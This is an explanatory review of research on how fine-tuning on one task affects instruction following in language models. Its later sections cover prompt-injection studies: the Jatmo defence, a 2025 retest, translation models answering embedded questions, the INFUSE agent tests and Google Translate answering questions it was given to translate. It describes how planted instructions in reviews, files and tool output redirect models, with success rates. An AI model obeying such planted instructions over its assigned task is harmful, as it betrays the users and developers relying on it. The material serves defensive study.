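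The average over the eight tasks hides most of the damage from standard fine-tuning. It fell only from 17.5 to 15.4 because a 27-point gain on CB, which closely resembles RTE, offset much of the collapse on six other tasks. CB has just 56 test questions, so that gain comes from 15 more correct answers.

The order of the two stages mattered. When the researchers trained the soft prompt and the weights together, the model got 0.75% of the trivia questions right. It got 0.83% with a random soft prompt that stayed fixed, and 0.03% with a worked example in ordinary words before each training input. Extra text in front of the input doesn't protect the model unless that text has already learned the format.

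Training on translation from English to French gave a more mixed result. After standard fine-tuning, the model tended to write French whatever the task, even when asked for German. The two-stage method carried over something useful to other languages, raising the model's score for German from 4.0 to 15.5 and for Romanian from 1.8 to 18.5. But the trivia score still fell from 17.6 to 13.6 and the score for news summaries from 6.4 to 1.5, so a soft prompt doesn't necessarily absorb everything that would make a model specialize.

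### Covered or erased

The two-stage model learned RTE and still answered trivia questions, so learning to judge statements doesn't require overwriting whatever produces trivia answers, and the loss under standard fine-tuning was avoidable. This suggests that standard fine-tuning masks the ability with a new habit more than it erases it. The results don't show that the ability is still intact in the model that answers "True" to everything, though, because the two-stage model never lost it.

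Other evidence comes from models after standard fine-tuning, which changed their behavior within a few hundred steps. That is quick for losing many separate abilities, and the models kept their scores only on tasks with a suitable format. One output also shows that a model can score almost zero and still have the knowledge being tested. Asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, the model trained on French translation repeated the question, answered "Milwaukee, Wisconsin" and went on to other questions. The answer is correct, but the whole output doesn't match the reference.

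A more direct test would be to prevent the fine-tuned model from writing "True" or "False" and see whether its trivia answers return, or to measure how much retraining it takes to restore them.

The experiment also has limits as evidence about instruction following. Its prompts contained a worked example, so it mainly tested in-context learning, although some prompts also had an instruction such as "Translate English to German". In addition, mT5 uses separate parts of the network to read the input and write the output, while most current language models use a single part, called a decoder, for both.

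Wang and colleagues tested one decoder-only model, PaLM 8B, but they trained it on French translation rather than true-or-false answers, and it forgot less. Standard fine-tuning lowered its trivia score from 44.7 to 37.1, while the two-stage method lowered it to 42.1. Its score for translation into German fell much further under standard fine-tuning, from 23.9 to 3.8, but only to 19.3 with the two-stage method.

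### Inferring the task from the prompt

Format specialization describes a fine-tuned model's behavior but doesn't explain why that behavior continues when a prompt is clearly for another task. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, propose that a model infers which task a prompt is for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model may then still be able to do another task but fail to infer that the prompt is for that task.

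They studied this in small transformers that learn linear regression from examples. Each prompt lists inputs x and outputs y = w · x plus some noise, where w is a hidden vector of weights, and the model has to predict y for a new x. In some prompts, w comes from a small fixed set of vectors that the model can memorize. In others, it is a fresh random vector, which the model has to estimate from the examples. The best prediction combines the two possibilities:

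ŷ = g × ŷ_fixed + (1 − g) × ŷ_fresh

Here g is the probability that w belongs to the fixed set, given the examples. By Bayes' rule,

g / (1 − g) = [a / (1 − a)] × [p(examples | fixed) / p(examples | fresh)]

where a is the share of training prompts that use the fixed set.

Suppose that a is 50% and that a prompt's examples are nine times as probable with a fresh vector as with one from the fixed set. Then g is 10%, and the model mostly relies on ordinary regression. Fine-tuning only on the fixed set might make the model act as if a were 99%. For the same prompt, g would then rise to 92%, and the model would rely mostly on its memorized vectors and predict badly, although it may be as good at regression as before.

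Kotha and colleagues found a corresponding trade-off, in which fine-tuning on the fixed set improved predictions for that set but worsened them for fresh vectors. To test whether the model could still do regression, they made the prompts look less like the fine-tuning data by multiplying every y by a constant, then divided the model's answer by the same constant. The scaled examples still follow a linear rule, but they fit the memorized vectors poorly. In the invented example, if scaling made the examples 10,000 times as probable with a fresh vector, g would fall to about 1%. Scaling recovered some of the lost accuracy without changing the weights.

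Kotha and colleagues tried the same idea on real language models. Because most fine-tuning data are in English, they translated prompts into other languages, which restored some of the in-context learning that instruction tuning had suppressed. This is better evidence than the two-stage method provides that the ability was hidden rather than lost, because changing only the prompt brought some of it back in the same model. But recovery was only partial, so a shift in which task the model infers may not be the whole explanation.

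One of Wang and colleagues' results fits this account well. They trained mT5 on a mixture of RTE and French translation, without soft prompts. Its trivia score was 15.8, compared with 0.15 after training on RTE alone and 0.03 after translation alone. Because the training data contained two formats, the model had to use the input to select the right one, and it apparently stayed sensitive to prompts for a third format. However, its scores for German and for news summaries were still below 1.

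In newer models, the mistaken inference can be about the question as well as the format. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that a tuned model trained on one classification task may keep answering the old question when a new prompt contains a different question about similar text. They also found that later instruction training largely fixes this.

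### What short factual answers do to an assistant

The models in *InstructReplay* show a similar split between what a model knows and how it responds. After training on short factual answers, they gave shorter replies, and their scores fell by an average of 45 points on IFEval and by 28 to 36 points on three tests of mathematics, reasoning and programming. On MMLU, where the researchers compared only the probabilities of the answer options, scores fell by an average of 0.4 points.

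Part of the loss came from the format of the outputs. On the reasoning test, the share of outputs from which a program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. But short replies don't explain all of the loss. On IFEval, the models' success rate fell by 11 points for rules about length and by at least 55 points for rules about structure or specific content. MMLU scores of this kind show that the model kept its knowledge, but not that it could still follow an instruction if prompted differently.

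The researchers also tried to prevent the damage with a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. They varied the text on which the penalty applied:

| Text on which the penalty applied | Change in IFEval score | Gain on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 15.2 |
| The factual training answers | −43.3 | 14.0 |
| Text the model wrote without a chat template | −14.2 | 15.6 |
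| The model's own replies to general instructions | −2.6 | 15.5 |

The penalty worked best on replies to ordinary instructions, where the model had to behave as an assistant. The factual answers helped little, perhaps partly because they covered only about a tenth as many tokens. But the last two versions used equal amounts of text, and the models learned about as many new facts with either. Keeping the old behavior for general requests barely reduced how much the models learned.

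### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

With its small adapter in place, LoRA has mixed results for instruction following, though developers often expect it to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In one sense it can't erase anything, because removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The table shows changes in IFEval scores, in points.

| Model and training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
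|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, facts about invented authors | −9.4 | −9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, facts about invented authors | −21.7 | −15.7 |
| Qwen2.5, Brazilian clinical guidelines, text from one generator | −3.9 | −11.1 |
| Qwen2.5, Brazilian clinical guidelines, text from four generators | −10.4 | −14.1 |

The results on invented authors come from Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, and those on clinical guidelines come from *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026). The second paper suggests that LoRA may have added strong new directions to the weights that interfere with instruction following, but it does not show that this was the cause.

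LoRA's reputation for causing less forgetting may come partly from the fact that it often learns less. In *InstructReplay*, it roughly halved the average drop in general benchmark scores compared with full fine-tuning, from 28.1 to 13.7 points, but its gain on the new facts was only a third as large. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B when both had learned about the same amount. On medical exam questions, the model lost 264 previously correct answers after full fine-tuning and 286 after LoRA. On MMLU, the figures were 188 and 176.

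LoRA's largest advantage comes from a different kind of model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, which reads text but isn't built to write it, on a series of classification tasks. Forgetting of earlier tasks averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the fully tuned model finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks less well initially. Because BERT can't answer a request in words, the result is weak evidence about instruction following.

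*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found in experiments on four commercial tasks that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss. After about two passes through the data, further training no longer improved the models' work on the task, while their ability to follow general instructions declined.

Prashant and colleagues offer a reason why the early steps might be especially harmful. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the increase in loss on old tasks at one training step is at most

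C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, L is the current training loss, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The loss is usually highest at the start, just when mT5 was learning its two-word format. The bound says how much a step could harm old abilities, not how much it does or which ones it affects.

They therefore scaled the learning rate by 1/√L, which made it smaller when the loss L was high. Qwen3-4B then learned the facts about invented authors about as well as with standard fine-tuning (83.3% against 83.5%), and its IFEval score rose by 0.5 points, whereas standard fine-tuning had lowered it by 9.4. Llama-3-8B's IFEval score did not change. As with the two-stage method, the models could learn the new material without losing their ability to follow instructions.

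These experiments measured instruction following but trained the models on facts or guidelines rather than labels. *Forget About It* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) did train decoder models as classifiers, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four text-classification tasks in turn. But it tested only how well the models retained the earlier classification tasks, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could still follow other instructions, such as a request to write a letter.

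In another of their experiments, Llama 2-7B, already trained on mathematics, lost nearly all of that ability when they trained it on legal questions. Periodically averaging its weights with those from before the legal training preserved much of the ability. With Qwen3-1.7B, strong averaging left the mathematics score only 0.4 points below its starting value, while accuracy on the legal tasks still rose by 46 points. Qwen evidently didn't have to move far from its old weights to learn the legal tasks. The experiment can't show whether Llama had forgotten mathematics or had only stopped writing out solutions.

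### Classifiers with a new output layer

Replacing or bypassing the ordinary output layer creates a different problem, because training then rewards only the classification score and not sensible text. In a pilot experiment in *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a language model's writing. During the classification training, they also prompted the model for answers in a set structure and counted how many responses a program could read.

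After the 11th pass through the training data, the model produced almost no usable text. By the 13th, most of its outputs were strings of word fragments from several languages. The damage had begun at the start of training, when the labels in the model's text started to agree less and less with those from its classification layer.

The model had stopped writing language at all, whereas format specialization would have meant giving every request a label or a short answer. This probably happened because training changed the internal numbers that the old output layer takes as input, and nothing kept the two compatible. The researchers describe the pilot only briefly, and they did not test whether a little training on ordinary text would have restored the model's writing. Its complete nonsense therefore doesn't prove that the underlying abilities were gone.

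To prevent the collapse, Yoon and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify and to write explanations at the same time, adding the two losses together:

L_total = L_classification + L_text

The researchers tested the model on predicting from hospital discharge notes whether patients would die within 30 or 90 days, and on checking medical claims against research abstracts. A program could parse between 97.6% and 100% of the model's written answers. Those answers had the same structure as the explanations in its training data, so the scores don't show whether the model could still follow an unrelated request, such as writing a tiramisu recipe.

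## Single-task models that meet an instruction in their input

People rarely ask a single-task model outright to do something else. More often, the text it processes contains an instruction. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model to summarize cookbook reviews, and one review includes the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". The model should treat that line as part of the text to summarize. If it writes a recipe instead, it has followed an embedded instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection when an attacker planted the instruction.

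In the earlier experiments, following the instruction was the right thing to do, but here it is a mistake. A model that writes the recipe can evidently still follow instructions, but one that writes the summary may have lost that ability or may just be doing its task correctly, since a good human assistant would ignore the line too. A low rate of instruction following is therefore hard to interpret.

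*INFUSE* (2026) tested general-purpose models as agents, with instructions planted in files and tool output. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. These models could follow instructions, so the failed attacks don't show that they lacked the ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed in only 3.2% of runs because a cost limit had cut its runs short. A model can also obey a planted instruction and still complete its original task, as GPT-5 often did.

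### Jatmo, a defense built on base models

Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, tried to make use of the fact that base models are bad at following instructions. They blame prompt injection on two things. Applications put the developer's instruction and the untrusted material into one text, and instruction tuning has taught the model to follow instructions wherever they appear in it. Their method avoids both:

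1. The developer collects inputs for one task, such as news articles to summarize. If there are none, GPT-4 can invent them.
2. A teacher model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, receives the developer's instruction with each input and writes an output.
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the inputs and outputs, leaving out the instruction.

The application then sends the new model only the material, without an instruction, because the model has learned the task from examples. Any instructions it encounters are therefore embedded in the material.

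The researchers trained a separate copy of OpenAI's base model davinci-002 for each of seven tasks, on at most 400 examples per task. In four tasks, the model wrote comments on code, summaries of product reviews, summaries of news articles, or translations from English into French. The other three were classification tasks, in which the model judged whether a film review was positive, whether a comment was toxic, or how similar two sentences were on a scale from 0 to 5. On all seven, the trained models came within 2% of the teacher's quality.

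Piet and colleagues then inserted instructions at the start, middle or end of the test inputs. They used 13 instructions per task and counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote the requested word and nothing else. For the four writing tasks, the table gives the success rate of the most effective instruction at each position.

| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo (start / middle / end) | Jatmo model (start / middle / end) |
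|---|---|---|
| Comments on code | 98% / 12% / 96% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Summaries of product reviews | 98% / 93% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Translation into French | 100% / 52% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Summaries of news articles | 99% / 71% / 100% | 1% / 0% / 0% |

On the three classification tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed the most effective instruction in 84% to 100% of cases, and the Jatmo models never did. Over all seven tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 87% and the Jatmo models averaged less than 0.5%.

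The paper also reports that only two of 23,400 attacks succeeded, which is less than 0.01%. This rate is lower than the 1% and 2% in the table because it covers every attempt, while the table covers only the best of the 13 instructions. With 13 instructions in three positions and 100 test inputs, each task has 3,900 attempts, so the count covers six tasks. The seventh, which it leaves out, was probably the similarity task, which had no middle position. The two successes match the table's 2% for product reviews, which is two of 100 sets. The 1% for news articles would be a third success, and the paper doesn't explain why the count omits it.

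The measure counted only outputs that were the bare word, so it missed partial obedience. Piet and colleagues read the news model's 3,900 outputs and found four partial successes. Two began with the demanded word and then summarized the article, and two were nonsense that contained the word. Counting these would still have given a very low rate for that task.

### What the zeros for classification mean

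The classification models kept davinci-002's ordinary output layer, so they could have produced the requested word. That they didn't is consistent with the format specialization described in the previous section, since they were trained only on outputs that were labels.

But the test could not detect whether an embedded instruction changed which label the model chose, which is the kind of obedience that matters most in a classifier. The instructions called for a word that was not one of the labels. If a line in a film review had made the model change "negative" to "positive", the output would have looked ordinary and would not have counted as a success. The zeros show that the models kept to their labels, but instructions in the text may still have influenced which label they chose.

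### The premise that base models can't follow instructions

Piet and colleagues expected these results because, in their words, language models "can only follow instructions once they have undergone instruction tuning". They reason that if a base model can't understand instructions, a copy trained on one task won't either.

The experiments in earlier sections contradict this premise. Base models answered requests when the prompt or decoding settings were suitable. Hewitt and colleagues also turned some base models into rough general assistants with single-task training much like Jatmo's, in one case with about as few examples.

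The Jatmo results can hold even though the premise is wrong. Hewitt and colleagues gave their models requests that looked nothing like the training inputs. A Jatmo model that summarizes news instead receives a news article containing an instruction, so most of its input looks just like its training data. The model trained on mathematics likewise kept its training style when a request resembled a mathematics problem. Real reviews also contain commands, such as advice to buy something else, and the teacher's outputs presumably treated these as part of the review. If so, training directly taught the model that commands in the material are not addressed to it.

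Piet and colleagues did not test their models on a request with no article around it, a test that would have separated the two explanations. They also did not test davinci-002 before training it, so it isn't clear whether the training stopped the model from following instructions or it didn't follow them to begin with.

The translation model was unstable when the researchers sampled at temperature 1, and gave good results only at a lower temperature. They suspect that it alternated between translating the text and continuing it, as the base model would.

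GPT-3.5-Turbo differed from the Jatmo models in three ways, so comparing them does not show how much each difference contributed to the gap. It was instruction-tuned, it had no training on the task, and its prompt was in the same text as the material. The researchers also picked ten of the 13 instructions for their success against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which may have made the gap look larger. They expected that training an instruction-tuned model on a single task would not protect it, but they did not test this.

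### The 2025 retest

For *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) built a dataset of 1,500 examples, each with three reviews of beauty products and a summary by GPT-3.5. They trained three base models on it with the Jatmo method, and trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same data for comparison. They then used an automated attack tool to produce 72 embedded instructions telling the model to add a word to the end of its summary, and 72 telling it to reveal the current date.

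| Model after training | Added the word | Revealed the date | Average | Overlap with reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

The study's clearest result is for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which already followed instructions before it was trained to summarize reviews. After that training, it still obeyed all 144 embedded instructions. Training on a single task evidently need not remove the ability to follow instructions, or even suppress it when the input looks like the training data.

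The base models obeyed far less often, but more often than in the original tests. Part of the increase must come from how Suri and McCrae measured obedience. They counted a summary that ended with the demanded word, whereas Piet and colleagues would have rejected it because the model had still written a summary. For the other type, Suri and McCrae looked for anything resembling a date or for phrases such as "current date", so a model that merely repeated part of the instruction could count as having obeyed it. The attacks were different too, so these results don't show that obedience rose from 0.5% to 10% or 25%.

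The samples are also small. The averages correspond to about 14, 36 and 16 successes out of 144. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 6% to 16% for the smallest model, 19% to 33% for Qwen1.5-4B and 7% to 17% for Llama. The interval for Qwen1.5-4B lies above the others, while the smallest model and Llama differ by only two successes. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the instructions the attack tool generated were variations on one another.

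Suri and McCrae observe that the models that wrote better summaries were also easier to attack. The two rankings match, but they cover only four models. GPT-3.5-Turbo also had an advantage on the overlap score, since a version of GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries. Excluding GPT-3.5-Turbo leaves only three models to support the trend, and two of them are nearly tied.

Three other differences make it hard to credit the gap between the base models and GPT-3.5-Turbo to instruction tuning alone:

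- **Size.** The paper lists GPT-3.5-Turbo at 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as Llama and 350 times as many as the smallest Qwen. Within the Qwen family, the larger model obeyed more often, so a much larger base model might have done so too. Size can't be the only factor, though, since Llama is larger than either Qwen model and obeyed less often than the 4-billion-parameter one.
- **Training method.** Suri and McCrae trained the base models with LoRA, which often teaches a model less than full fine-tuning does. The low overlap scores suggest that these models had learned the task only partly, and more thorough training might have made them ignore more of the instructions. But GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized well and obeyed every time, so learning the task well is no protection in itself.
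- **Pretraining data.** Qwen 1.5 apparently had instruction data added to its pretraining, so its two models may not have been free of instruction tuning to begin with.

Llama-2-7B is the best evidence that a base model trained on one task can obey instructions in its input. It obeyed about 12 times out of 72 when told to add a word and four times when told to reveal the date. Suri and McCrae attribute this to "residual instruction-following" learned from tutorials and similar web pages. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the results with those of untrained models or models pretrained on other text. Some attacks also made models abandon the summary and write irrelevant code. This shows that the models could still do something other than summarize after training, but it isn't instruction following.

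### Translating a question or answering it

Translation clearly shows the conflict between performing a task on a text and responding to that text. If the text to translate is "Why do veins appear blue?", the correct output is the same question in another language. A system that explains the color of veins has answered the question instead of translating it.

*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) tested models on 817 factual questions in English and their translations into German, French, Romanian and Russian. One version of the text contained only the question, and the other added an instruction to answer the question instead of translating it. The models had no special training for this experiment and received a prompt asking for a translation, in some cases with one worked example.

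The usual measure of translation quality, overlap with a reference translation, was misleading. One good translation scored 23, while an answer to the question scored 39 because it reused more of the reference's words. The researchers instead counted the outputs that ended with a question mark. This test is crude because an untranslated copy of the question passes, and nonsense and answers both fail.

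The table shows how the results changed with size when the text contained the embedded instruction.

| Family | Parameters | Instruction-tuned? | Share of outputs that ended with a question mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 61 million to 3 billion | No | No clear trend |
| FLAN-T5 | 61 million to 3 billion | Yes | No clear trend |
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | No | From English into German and French, highest at the middle sizes and much lower at 175 billion |
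| InstructGPT | 350 million to 175 billion | Yes | Same pattern, but two later 175-billion versions reversed it |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | No | Fell with size without a worked example, but rose or dipped only slightly with one |
| Llama 2-chat | 7 to 70 billion | Yes | Lowest at the middle size |

With the embedded instruction, the score of GPT-3, a base model, dropped at 175 billion parameters. Without it, the score generally rose with size, so the instruction must have caused the drop. The largest GPT-3 may have been better than the smaller ones at following the instruction, although nobody had tuned it to follow any. But the count of question marks doesn't show how many of its failures were answers.

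The decline in the base Llama 2 models is weaker evidence. Without a worked example in the prompt, their scores also fell on plain questions as model size increased, so the embedded instruction may have contributed little to the decline. When asked to translate from English, these models mostly repeated the question, which the measure counted as a success. Including a single example translation largely removed the problem.

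The tuned models show why obedience to an embedded instruction doesn't simply increase with the ability to follow instructions. Sun and Miceli-Barone print the outputs of several InstructGPT models told to translate the question about veins into German. The smallest model wrote an English sentence about blood flow. The next two wrote a German question, though the larger one garbled it. The first 175-billion-parameter version answered in German that the blood in veins has a high oxygen content. Two later versions of the same size translated the entire text, including the instruction not to translate it.

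The smaller models that produced a question may not have understood the embedded instruction. The two latest versions probably understood it but gave priority to the translation request. A researcher who saw only that an output was a German question couldn't tell these cases apart.

Outputs ended with a question mark more often when the models translated from German into English than from English into German. Averaged over all models, the rates were 90% and 73% for plain questions, and 63% and 49% with the embedded instruction. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that text in the language a model knows best is more distracting. This would fit models learning to follow instructions mostly from English text, whether in pretraining or in tuning.

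### Models fine-tuned for translation

These were all general-purpose models prompted to translate, so they don't show what training for translation does. To prepare their questions, the researchers translated them with mBART-50, a model fine-tuned for translation, because they assumed it had no tendency to answer questions.

A second study, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024), compared general-purpose models with the systems that entered a 2024 translation competition, eleven of which were language models fine-tuned for translation. GPT-4o mini judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table combines its judgments with the share of outputs that ended in a question mark.

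| Type of system | Plain question: judged an answer | Plain question: question mark | With instruction: judged an answer | With instruction: question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6% | 98% | 46% | 62% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 98% | 26% | 95% |
| Online translation services | 7% | 100% | 14% | 94% |
| Other translation systems | 6% | 78% | 22% | 72% |

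Training for translation lowered the share of answers from 46% to 26%, by the judge's count. In four other versions of the test, the share ranged from 13% to 39% for general-purpose models and from 10% to 31% for those fine-tuned for translation. Miceli-Barone and Sun conclude that the training steers models away from other tasks.

A rate of 26% would still mean that translation models often follow embedded instructions, but it is probably too high. With the instruction present, 95% of these models' outputs ended in a question mark, so the judge must have classed many such outputs as answers, though few answers end that way. It also classed as answers 22% of the outputs from the other translation systems, which include conventional models built only to translate. Those models would not be expected to answer questions at all.

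The question marks suggest a much lower rate. Adding the instruction lowered the share of question marks by three percentage points for the translation models and by 36 points for the general-purpose ones. An average of several signs of a successful attack rose from 0.26 to 0.28 for the translation models and from 0.26 to 0.41 for the others. The translation models may have answered occasionally, but the study doesn't establish that they did so a quarter of the time.

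The comparison also involves different models. The general-purpose group included GPT-4 and Claude 3, while many of the translation models were smaller. Measuring the effect of the training would require testing the same model before and after.

A model fine-tuned for translation may not be a single-task model, because its fine-tuning data may include general instructions. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), such data made up 30% of the supervised fine-tuning mixture for Google's open translation models. The developers added it to keep the models from overfitting to translation and to preserve their ability to follow instructions. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation for 1,600 languages, general conversational instructions make up 42% of the base fine-tuning data and translation only 25%. If such a model answers a question in the text it is given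 to translate, its developers may have trained it to answer questions.

### Google Translate answers questions

In February 2026, people noticed that Google Translate sometimes answered questions instead of only translating them. Two months earlier, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) had announced that Google built its new text translation with Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. The post doesn't mention which model the service uses or how Google trained it.

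A Tumblr user first showed that Google Translate could answer questions it was given to translate, using Chinese questions accompanied by an English instruction. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026) repeated most of these tests on February 7. The service translated the question and added an answer, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. This worked when translating from five languages into English, but not when translating out of English. The service answered one question only about half the time.

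When the author reworded the instruction or wrote it in another language, the service translated it instead of following it. A general ability to follow instructions should still work when the wording changes, so the model may have been reacting to something specific in the original wording. But the questions could vary widely, and a reader got a coherent four-sentence continuation of a phrase about two people, which takes more than recognizing a fixed wording.

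Other answers had the form of a reply without the content. The service wrote only "Yes, here is a poem" when asked for a poem, and it answered a question about hair color with a sentence that had a blank to fill in.

Some readers of the post saw the same behavior, others could not reproduce it, and several got different results on phones than on desktop computers. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on February 9 that the new Advanced mode sometimes chatted and that switching to the Classic mode prevented this. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* adds that Google had not publicly addressed the problem. The readers may therefore have been testing different systems without knowing it.

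The post's title attributes the answers to a base model behind task-specific fine-tuning, but the author acknowledges not knowing which model Google uses. The service described itself as a large language model trained by Google, but its self-descriptions are poor evidence because it also claimed to be a teacher and to have a family.

If Google fine-tuned a base model on translations alone, the answers would show that instruction following can survive such training. Google may instead have mixed in general instructions, as it did for TranslateGemma, or prompted an ordinary Gemini model to translate. A prompted model would have had no single-task training, and its answers would be the same kind of failure that Sun and Miceli-Barone had found in general-purpose models two years earlier.
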